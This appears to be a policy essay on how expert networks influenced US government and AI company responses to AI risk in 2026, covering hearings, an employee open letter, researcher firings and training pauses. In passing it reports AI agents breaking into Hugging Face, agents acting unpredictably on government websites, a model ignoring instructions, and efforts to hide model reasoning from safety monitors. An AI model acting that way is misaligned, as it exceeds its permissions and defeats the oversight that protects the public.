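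They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many also thought the government's existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread widely. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

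*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and a pandemic begins while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI had transformed biological threats or only made them somewhat worse, and about whether to restrict the models or pursue the people misusing them. Their highest priority was better monitoring and earlier warning of disease outbreaks.

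These findings suggest that experts could have the most effect in a real crisis by helping to identify the attacker, since that would largely determine the response. RAND published its rogue AI report in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In that case the culprit was known, but outside investigators still depended on the company for access. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI let METR investigate only one of several incidents and gave it six days on site.

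The RAND exercises gave researchers several hours with senior officials. Neither report traces what participants did afterwards, so we can't tell whether any of them asked for a response plan. RAND could find out fairly cheaply by interviewing participants a year later. It could also interview officials who signed up but could not attend, as a comparison, because people who volunteer for an exercise on AI disasters may already be planning for one.

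In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had earlier described a bad future, recommended a better one in "AI 2040: Plan A". The plan proposes that the United States and China pause frontier AI research for a couple of years, with ways for each to check that the other is complying. During the pause, people would build more data centres and get much more economic benefit from existing AI. A writer for Semafor thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the aim had been careful analysis rather than persuasion, and said he hoped people with more political skill would turn it into a compelling plan.

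That division of labour is reasonable if someone takes on the other half, but so far the American government hasn't. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. "Plan A" has had some press attention, but there is no sign that it has affected a decision.

### Testimony and briefings

Kokotajlo, Painter and Hobbhahn spent about two and a half hours with senators at a 30 September hearing of a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, chaired the hearing, and Andy Kim was the senior Democrat. Kokotajlo used his five minutes to explain how automated AI research could go wrong. He said that the group of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face numbered about a thousand, and that companies that automated their research would have groups hundreds of times larger.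 Human managers would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what their own companies were doing.

Kokotajlo recommended that Congress make the AI industry far more transparent and that companies put less of their computing power into automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. If they reduced that share to 10% and their total computing power stayed the same, they would have a fifth as much for research. They could use the freed computing power to serve customers, lower prices and study safety. He said the test of whether companies were really holding back was whether progress towards automated research slowed down.

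The observer whom thezvi quotes at length was struck by the senators' grasp of technical terms. He also reported that all of them wanted much tougher legal liability for AI developers and new laws soon. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. The observer was delighted by this and clearly sympathetic to the witnesses, so another viewer might have been less impressed. He also warned that the subcommittee was a small part of Congress.

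The senators' favourite remedy was liability, which Kokotajlo had not proposed. It is a familiar legal tool, and many of them would probably have suggested it without hearing from a forecaster. Hawley had also been interested in the subject for years, and he and Blumenthal were already proposing licences for AI companies in 2023. The hearing is good evidence that these senators were paying attention and could follow a technical argument, but much weaker evidence that the witnesses changed the senators' minds.

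Nate Soares's crowded September meeting with members of Congress is more revealing because it can be compared with his earlier efforts. He told a reporter that he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention. His message had hardly changed, so Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation must explain most of the difference in his access. But he also had the impression that the members had never asked such basic questions before, and people who have only just asked a question are probably easier to influence than people who settled on an answer years ago.

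The network's vocabulary has also spread. On 16 September a bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to advance AI guardrails and described recent incidents as "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). AI safety researchers have long used that phrase for a small accident that reveals a larger danger, but it is also ordinary English, so not every use of it is evidence of their influence.

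### Ready proposals

In July, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking governments to prepare to slow frontier AI. Within weeks the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had produced a detailed response. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They therefore looked for measures that would be worth taking anyway, and set five conditions. A measure should:

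- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone would be likely to misuse.

Their 23 measures cover transparency, the government's own expertise, risk management, ways to verify international agreements, society's resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. Congress would require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but companies would decide how much to publish about the science of AI progress. If slowing down became necessary, the government would define thresholds at which automated research is likely to be dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources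 from the riskiest research to safety or the spread of existing AI.

This is close to Kokotajlo's advice on computing power, except that he wants companies to start now and Fist and colleagues would wait for a threshold. An official can support most of the list without deciding who is right about the next two years, which helps when forecasts shift by years within a few months.

It is harder to argue that the list changed what Congress did. Moran introduced his AI Incident Reporting Act in June, and the FRONTIER Act followed in July. The FRONTIER Act would already require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Fist and colleagues, who cite both bills, may have talked to the people who drafted them, but the list came out too late to have caused either one.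 It could still affect amendments. Its less familiar items, such as technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other, would be easier to trace to the list if they appeared in a bill.

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico he made the request because the plan wasn't final. That September, Alstott testified about AI's existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had reinforced his fear.

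Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licences the same year. Sam Altman and other experts had also publicly asked Congress for licences, so Alstott would deserve much credit for the proposal only if an unusual detail appeared in both his text and theirs. The public list from the Institute for Progress is far easier to study, and opponents can answer it, whereas critics could not challenge Alstott's plan because they didn't know about it. His plan may still have reached more of the right people in its first month.

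### The White House response

President Trump has so far resisted most of this advice. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's resignation, a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that he had none and said he worried about failing to win at AI. According to former officials, some people in his administration wanted to do more about safety but were afraid of getting ahead of him.

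Michael Garcia, who helped lead policy at the government's cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives phone the president when they hear about a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. David Sacks's call about the June executive order fits this description. Like forecasting networks, the executives exert influence by giving private advice as a trusted source, but they have better access than any forecaster. The order Trump eventually signed still left out open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

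Association with the network has also become a political liability for some officials. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of attacks on effective altruism in one month. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. In a 2024 survey, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which makes the movement an easy target for a Republican administration.

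The attacks don't seem to have made Americans less worried. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But a Republican official has to worry more about the president than about public opinion. If quoting METR's numbers makes colleagues suspect that she belongs to a hostile movement, she may stop even if she thinks the numbers are right.

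In late September Trump held a lunch at the White House for technology executives, where representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety pact. It was 308 words long, according to AP. The companies agreed to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their work. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". The administration gave no details of how it would check compliance. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that companies' voluntary commitments under President Biden had included specific guidelines for tests and public reports.

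The September warnings probably deserve some credit for the pact, since the White House seems to have had little other reason to hold such a ceremony. But the companies signed nearly the opposite of what the network's best-known members wanted. Kokotajlo was asking for outsiders to see inside the companies, and Christiano wanted the world to judge them by results it could verify. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said the pact was no substitute for law. The pact may even have made a law less likely by giving politicians who opposed one an argument against it.

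Trump adopted one of the network's terms, "superintelligence", which Nick Bostrom's book had made common among people who feared losing control of AI. By October the administration was calling AI "Super Intelligence", and Trump had appointed a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States dominant in it. He announced that the White House would regard anyone who used a different term as the enemy. Officials can repeat experts' language while pursuing different goals, so repetition may be a poor measure of the experts' success.

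Anton Leicht describes American AI policy in 2026 as a series of executive orders that officials announce, delay, reverse and then ignore, so a favourable phrase in an order may not be worth much. A law would last longer, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none that governs the development of frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act were still bills.

The network has much more access to government than it did in 2023, when Politico raised concerns about a dozen or so fellows. Over the same period, federal oversight has mostly weakened. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and his administration cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government. The export controls of June 2026 were an exception, but they lasted less than three weeks. The 2024 election explains much of this decline, and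 oversight might have weakened further without the experts in government. Even so, the network's greater access has not given it control over federal rules.

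## How networks influence AI companies

An AI company can change course within a week because it doesn't need a vote in Congress or a president's signature. Many members of trusted networks work at these companies and know people who do similar work at a competitor. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter is a good case for judging what networks can get companies to do because its text, the signatories' names and the companies' replies are all public.

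### What the letter asked for

The letter's one request was that the American government support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the letter, AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. Governments and companies might then want more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist yet.

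The letter did not ask any company to slow down in July. Someone could sign it without contradiction while hoping that AI would advance at full speed for another five years, provided that somebody was developing ways to slow or stop it.

The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 names on the first day. There were 1,224 a day later, and by early August the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324.

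thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a breakdown by company from the first evening, which used LinkedIn for the number of staff.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The staff figures include lawyers and salespeople, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than everyone else. Even so, only about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed, and almost nobody from Elon Musk's xAI had.

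It is less clear who wrote the letter. Bloomberg reported that it was circulating before its release. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had credited OpenAI itself with helping to shape the language. The Stanford Review found that two nonprofits helped organise the letter. Several groups probably influenced it, and it matters which had the most say. If researchers wrote it and their bosses then endorsed it, it is evidence that staff can influence a company. If executives approved the wording in advance, it may show only what they were already willing to accept.

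Anthropic and OpenAI immediately endorsed the letter. Anthropic noted that its chief executive had signed and that it had identified the same need in research published in June. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Neither company promised to do anything by a particular date.

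### Why people who disagreed could all sign

thezvi attributes the letter's success to three choices of wording. The letter separated preparing to intervene from intervening. It used the word "pace", which leaves room for a modest slowdown, where earlier campaigns had asked for a pause or a shutdown. It also didn't spell out the worst risks, so people could sign without agreeing that AI might kill everyone.

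The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed despite supporting this wording. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they want to survive. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and had thought the June executive order was probably worse than nothing, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan would be negligent. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

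Because of the same wording, we can't tell from the list of signatures how many signatories would support slowing down this year, or what evidence would persuade the rest. The wording also meant that endorsing the letter required little of the companies. On 3 September OpenAI released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on schedule, although its leaders said at the launch that they were finding it harder to understand and monitor their systems.

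The Next Web collected three objections that critics raised within a day. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the chief executives who signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected large companies of using safety rules to keep out smaller competitors.

Catalini's objection is weaker against the letter than against a unilateral slowdown, because the letter called for an international effort. Sinofsky's objection is the hardest to answer. The letter's reply is that stopping alone achieves little if everyone else continues. That is true, but an executive who believes it can still take smaller steps alone, and we can judge his sincerity partly by whether he does.

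### Common knowledge

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" as AI speeds up research. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. He also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

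A fact can be widely known without being common knowledge. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, one employee wrote in a staff group chat, "Jacob took the group chat public". Many of Coxon's colleagues already shared his worries and had told each other so. But an OpenAI researcher outside the chat might not have known this, and Anthropic's staff could not be sure that she knew. Once Coxon's post had spread worldwide, everybody knew and could assume that everybody else did too.

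Schulman spoke only of the need for coordination. He did not ask whether a letter like this could help companies that are willing to slow down but unsure about their rivals. That depends on what each company wants. Suppose two companies each rank the possible outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

| What happens | Value to a cautious company | Value to a ruthless company |
|---|---|---|
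| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races and the rival slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. A cautious company gets 4p on average by slowing down, and 3p + 2(1 − p) by racing. Slowing down is better if p is above two thirds. Two cautious companies that each put the chance at 50% will both race, even though each would prefer that both slow down. If something convinces each company that its rival is also cautious and knows that the company is cautious too, both can slow down without anyone forcing them.

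A ruthless company gets 5p + 2(1 − p) by racing, which is more than the 4p it gets by slowing down, whatever p is. Common knowledge therefore doesn't change its choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios and many others call the AI race. The only ways to change the company's choice are to punish racing or to make slowing down more valuable.

It is hard to tell which column describes the real companies. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended the meeting. Both a cautious chief executive and a ruthless one who hoped the others would slow down first would say that. A company therefore needs some way of seeing what its rivals are doing, rather than relying on their word. Ruthless companies that a government wants to hold to an agreement also need this.

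### How signatures spread

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 that shows how much can depend on one person. For example, 100 employees might each be willing to sign a letter once a certain number of others have. The first has a threshold of 0 and signs regardless. The second has a threshold of 1, the third has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first signature is enough for the second employee to sign, those two are enough for the third, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

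Without the employee whose threshold is 1, the first employee still signs, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures. A reporter would see a mass movement in the first case and one unusual employee in the second, even though the 99 employees who appear in both have the same views.

Trust can close the gap because an employee's threshold for signing usually comes from fear, such as fear of annoying her manager or looking foolish. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told reporters that people in AI had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme. A friend's signature reassures her more than a stranger's does. So does trusting the organiser not to change the text, or believing the organiser's claim that twenty more people are about to sign.

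| The group | Number who sign |
|---|---|
| 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The person with threshold 1 is missing | 1 |
| The same, but the person with threshold 50 will follow her friend, the first signatory | 50 |
| The same gap, but trust lowers everyone's threshold by one | 99 |

In the third row, the friend takes the missing person's place, and the signatures continue until they reach the gap she left at 50. The last row has no gap.

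The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have recruited most of its signatories before publication. Of the 1,324 people who had signed by early August, 86% had done so by the end of the first day. They presumably signed after a colleague approached them, while the list was still private, and seeing a chief scientist's name on it must have made many of them more willing to sign. At Anthropic the chief executive had signed, so employees had little reason to fear that signing would harm their careers.

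The model also implies that signature counts don't reliably measure how worried employees are. Anthropic's share of signatories was five times Google DeepMind's, but its staff aren't necessarily five times as worried. xAI's employees may be just as worried as Meta's but have nobody willing to sign first. The 1,324 signatures also aren't all independent judgements. People who sign because their friends have signed add support to a letter but no evidence, like the later analysts in an information cascade.

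A less tidy example of the same process occurred in September. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly backed Coxon on the day of his post. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for a slowdown that week, and by Friday Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind employee, had written that he feared AI would kill us all. Coxon had given up his job, but each of them could see that the others who had spoken out before them still had theirs.

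### Why companies listen to their researchers

Most employers could ignore a letter signed by their employees, but AI companies find this harder because very few people can do the work that improves their best models. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for researchers pushed some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that AI companies' employees have skills that are hard to replace and may agree with one another on issues such as AI safety.

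A researcher who resigns over safety can also make recruitment harder, because the people a company wants to hire are often her friends. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are afraid their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. He thinks public criticism has achieved a remarkable amount for the little effort put into it, partly because of this fear and partly because many employees want to do the right thing.

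Curi's best examples concern OpenAI's politics. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. These were real changes. In September the New York politician Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several other states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

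But outside pressure pushed in the same direction as the staff. By September voters disliked AI companies, regulators were investigating OpenAI, and some regulation looked inevitable. Even without hearing from researchers, an executive might have decided to shape the rules rather than oppose them all. OpenAI told Curi that it ultimately bases its positions on how its own technology behaves and how fast it is improving. The $25 million is the strongest example of staff influence, because researchers had objected to that particular group and the company gained nothing obvious in Washington by dropping it. A source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

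Staff have less power when a customer is important enough. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the two companies signed an open letter in February supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time, and Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* describes employees who were angry afterwards. Google had given up Project Maven in 2018 after a larger protest, but OpenAI's deal shows that employees with scarce skills evidently don't always get their way.

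Researchers' power may not last either. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers worry they will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of building models. The July letter was about this same automation. If a company can replace its best researchers with AI, their signatures will matter no more than anyone else's, just when pacing matters most. Researchers who want to use their influence therefore have a reason to use it early.

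### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety, and Wang had signed a letter that summer calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

The dispute was about the kind of contact that trusted networks depend on. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how it developed. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and safety researchers read this text for signs of bad behaviour. In the summer, employees of several companies heard about efforts to build models that would do more of their thinking without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies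 to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it within OpenAI and helped write a similar one. He said that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

On 1 September a news site reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and, according to Balesni, suspected Greenblatt. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company fired all three.

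OpenAI and the researchers each give a coherent account of the firings. OpenAI said that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed its statement in full). The researchers denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak, who had been on the team working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, said that talking to METR was his job. Greenblatt, who was also helping with that investigation, denied leaking anything confidential to reporters. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had opened one email by mistake, through access she had asked the company to remove.

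Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages, some of which were set to disappear. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, since a rival could copy a new design within months. A company that had no objection to its staff's opinions could still fire people for private chats with someone it suspected of leaking. But the dismissals can deter the researchers' colleagues regardless of who was right. Korbak said some of them were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. In Granovetter's example, a dismissal that raised everyone's threshold by one would leave nobody willing to sign first.

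Fear does not keep everyone silent. In November, more than two dozen people spoke to Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and several worried that executives would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Most of their comments were anonymous, though, and anonymous complaints do less than signed ones to encourage others to speak out.

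The three were also safety specialists. Researchers who can make models more capable have the most bargaining power, and a company may find it easier to lose people whose work slows it down. If so, threats to leave from the most worried employees will not always sway the company, and a letter has more influence when the chief scientists sign it too.

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were replacing informal contact with formal access. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR staff use its offices, internal tools and systems much as employees do, but not to see its model designs. OpenAI ran a trial with people from METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Official access is easier to defend than a Signal chat and harder to cut off suddenly. But the company decides in advance what official visitors may see, and the model designs Anthropic withheld are close to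 the subject that Balesni and Greenblatt had been discussing.

### What the companies did

The companies' main steps came in the three months after Coxon's resignation.

| Date (2026) | Company | Step | Could it act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic | Permanent access for outside evaluators | Yes |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Promise to do the same | Yes |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Pause in training its newest models | Yes |
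| Late September | OpenAI | No release of Astra 6.1 | Yes |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Yes |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposal for agreed limits on capabilities | No |

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI was starting to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He thought such a group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He hoped slowing down would give safety research an extra year or two.

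The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three steps he proposed. First, each leading company would permanently give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether it follows its own safety rules during and after training. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He still wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

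The order makes sense given the cautious companies described above. Each needs to be fairly sure that its rivals are slowing down, and evaluators inside the building can provide better evidence of this than a chief executive's promise. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic's threshold for this step was 0 and OpenAI's was about 1.

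Leaders of the other companies were divided. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg argued that each company should set its own pace, because it would be liable for any harm its models caused, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia rejected a pause, as Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reported. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so a researcher's signature evidently doesn't commit his employer.

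OpenAI's pauses look more like reactions to accidents. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause model training in July. It paused again on 28 September, after its agents behaved unpredictably on federal government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. It also cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model, which was unreliable and often ignored instructions (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*), though a company might well hold back such a product for ordinary commercial reasons. In November OpenAI publicly acknowledged that safety requirements had interrupted training and delayed a release, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. By then it had a newer version of Astra, so the interruptions can't have set it back much.

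The network's influence is easier to see in September than in July. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in late August, shook Coxon, who resigned days later. His post led other researchers to speak up, and employees pressed their executives for a pause. Amodei's essay came out within the week. One path of influence ran from an outside group of analysts, through a company's staff, to its chief executive.

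That path doesn't show how much the staff changed Amodei's mind. In early June, before the break-in and the letter, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and Amodei signed the letter. He may have needed little persuading. Altman, a leading advocate of fast progress, is a better test. By late July he was telling reporters that AI companies would need to pace themselves, and he discussed this with the White House. But he said the break-in had affected him viscerally, and it happened shortly before the letter, so we can't easily separate their effects on him. The staff clearly gave him the word "pace", which appears in his statements, Amodei's title and OpenAI's endorsement, but officials have shown how easily people can adopt a network's vocabulary without its aims.

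### The steps of 30 November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model until January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

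In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, its staff can prepare for the training run while they wait, and its rivals aren't waiting. If every leading company had stopped all work for six weeks, dangerous capabilities would presumably have arrived about six weeks later.

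A delay of two or three days is too short for safety researchers to accomplish much, but it may still have some value as a signal. A cautious rival that had put the chance of Anthropic slowing down at 50% now has a reason to raise that estimate, especially since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors seldom like delays. However, a small sacrifice is weak evidence that a company would make a large one.

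On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would rise over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal needs a common measure of ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word that comes next, its perplexity over N words is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

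Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on the problem together. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it, he said, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

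Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July letter. Their exchange is the closest thing so far to what Schulman asked for in his comment, because scientists at rival companies were designing a mechanism in public before any government required one. They haven't yet agreed on a measure or a limit.

### Critics of the companies' promises

On 18 November, twelve days before Anthropic announced its delay, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people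 who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

A serious objection to relying on insiders is that a company can employ hundreds of worried researchers, endorse their letter and still build the thing they fear. Their presence may also make the company look safer than it is. Anthropic's usual defence is that if careful companies stopped, less careful ones would lead. That argument could justify almost any speed, since there will nearly always be a less careful company somewhere. It would be more convincing if Anthropic stated in advance the conditions under which it would stop regardless of its rivals, but in February it dropped commitments of that kind.

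The statement may have contributed to the November delay, since Anthropic was about to sell shares and had an obvious reason to answer the charge. But a decision of this size would normally take longer than twelve days, and Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September.

Wiblin's more specific complaint concerns a draft federal law that, he reports, Anthropic circulated privately. Under the draft, the government could stop a company from training a model only if the commerce secretary personally took a detailed case to one federal court. The government would have to prove an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic should at least explain why it signed a public request for brakes on AI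 development and then drafted a law that makes them very hard to use. It may fear an administration that suspended two of its models in June with little warning. That would justify requiring a judge, but it is a poor reason to make the government prove everything again every 45 days.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to slow down together also have to worry about competition law. Two people with knowledge of the matter told reporters in September that Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble if they agreed between themselves to pause, according to The Irish Times. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

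American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers said that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that they could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended an agreement to train smaller models by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

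The rule exists for good reasons. Customers would pay more for AI if the leading companies stopped competing, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had chosen a limit to protect the public or their profits.

The July letter avoids this antitrust problem. American courts generally protect competitors who petition the government together, even if they would benefit from what they ask for, and employees who sign in a personal capacity aren't making an agreement between companies. Anthropic's delay is also fairly safe, because the company decided on it alone. OpenAI's capability limits are a harder case, since they would work only if rivals accepted them. Publishing technical measures, as Kaplan did, carries less risk than agreeing in private on how fast to develop AI.

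Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements, or the government could set the limits itself, leaving companies nothing to negotiate. The government would probably want to supervise any agreement closely and give customers and smaller rivals a say. But on the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause because China won't. While the administration holds that view, companies that want to slow down are mostly limited to steps like Anthropic's, which each company can take alone but which gain very little time.

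## Whether official bodies, emergency teams or AI forecasters could do the job

A minister who doesn't want to depend on an informal network of acquaintances could turn to an official panel, a professional emergency team or AI forecasters. To do without the network entirely, she would have to replace five things it supplies.

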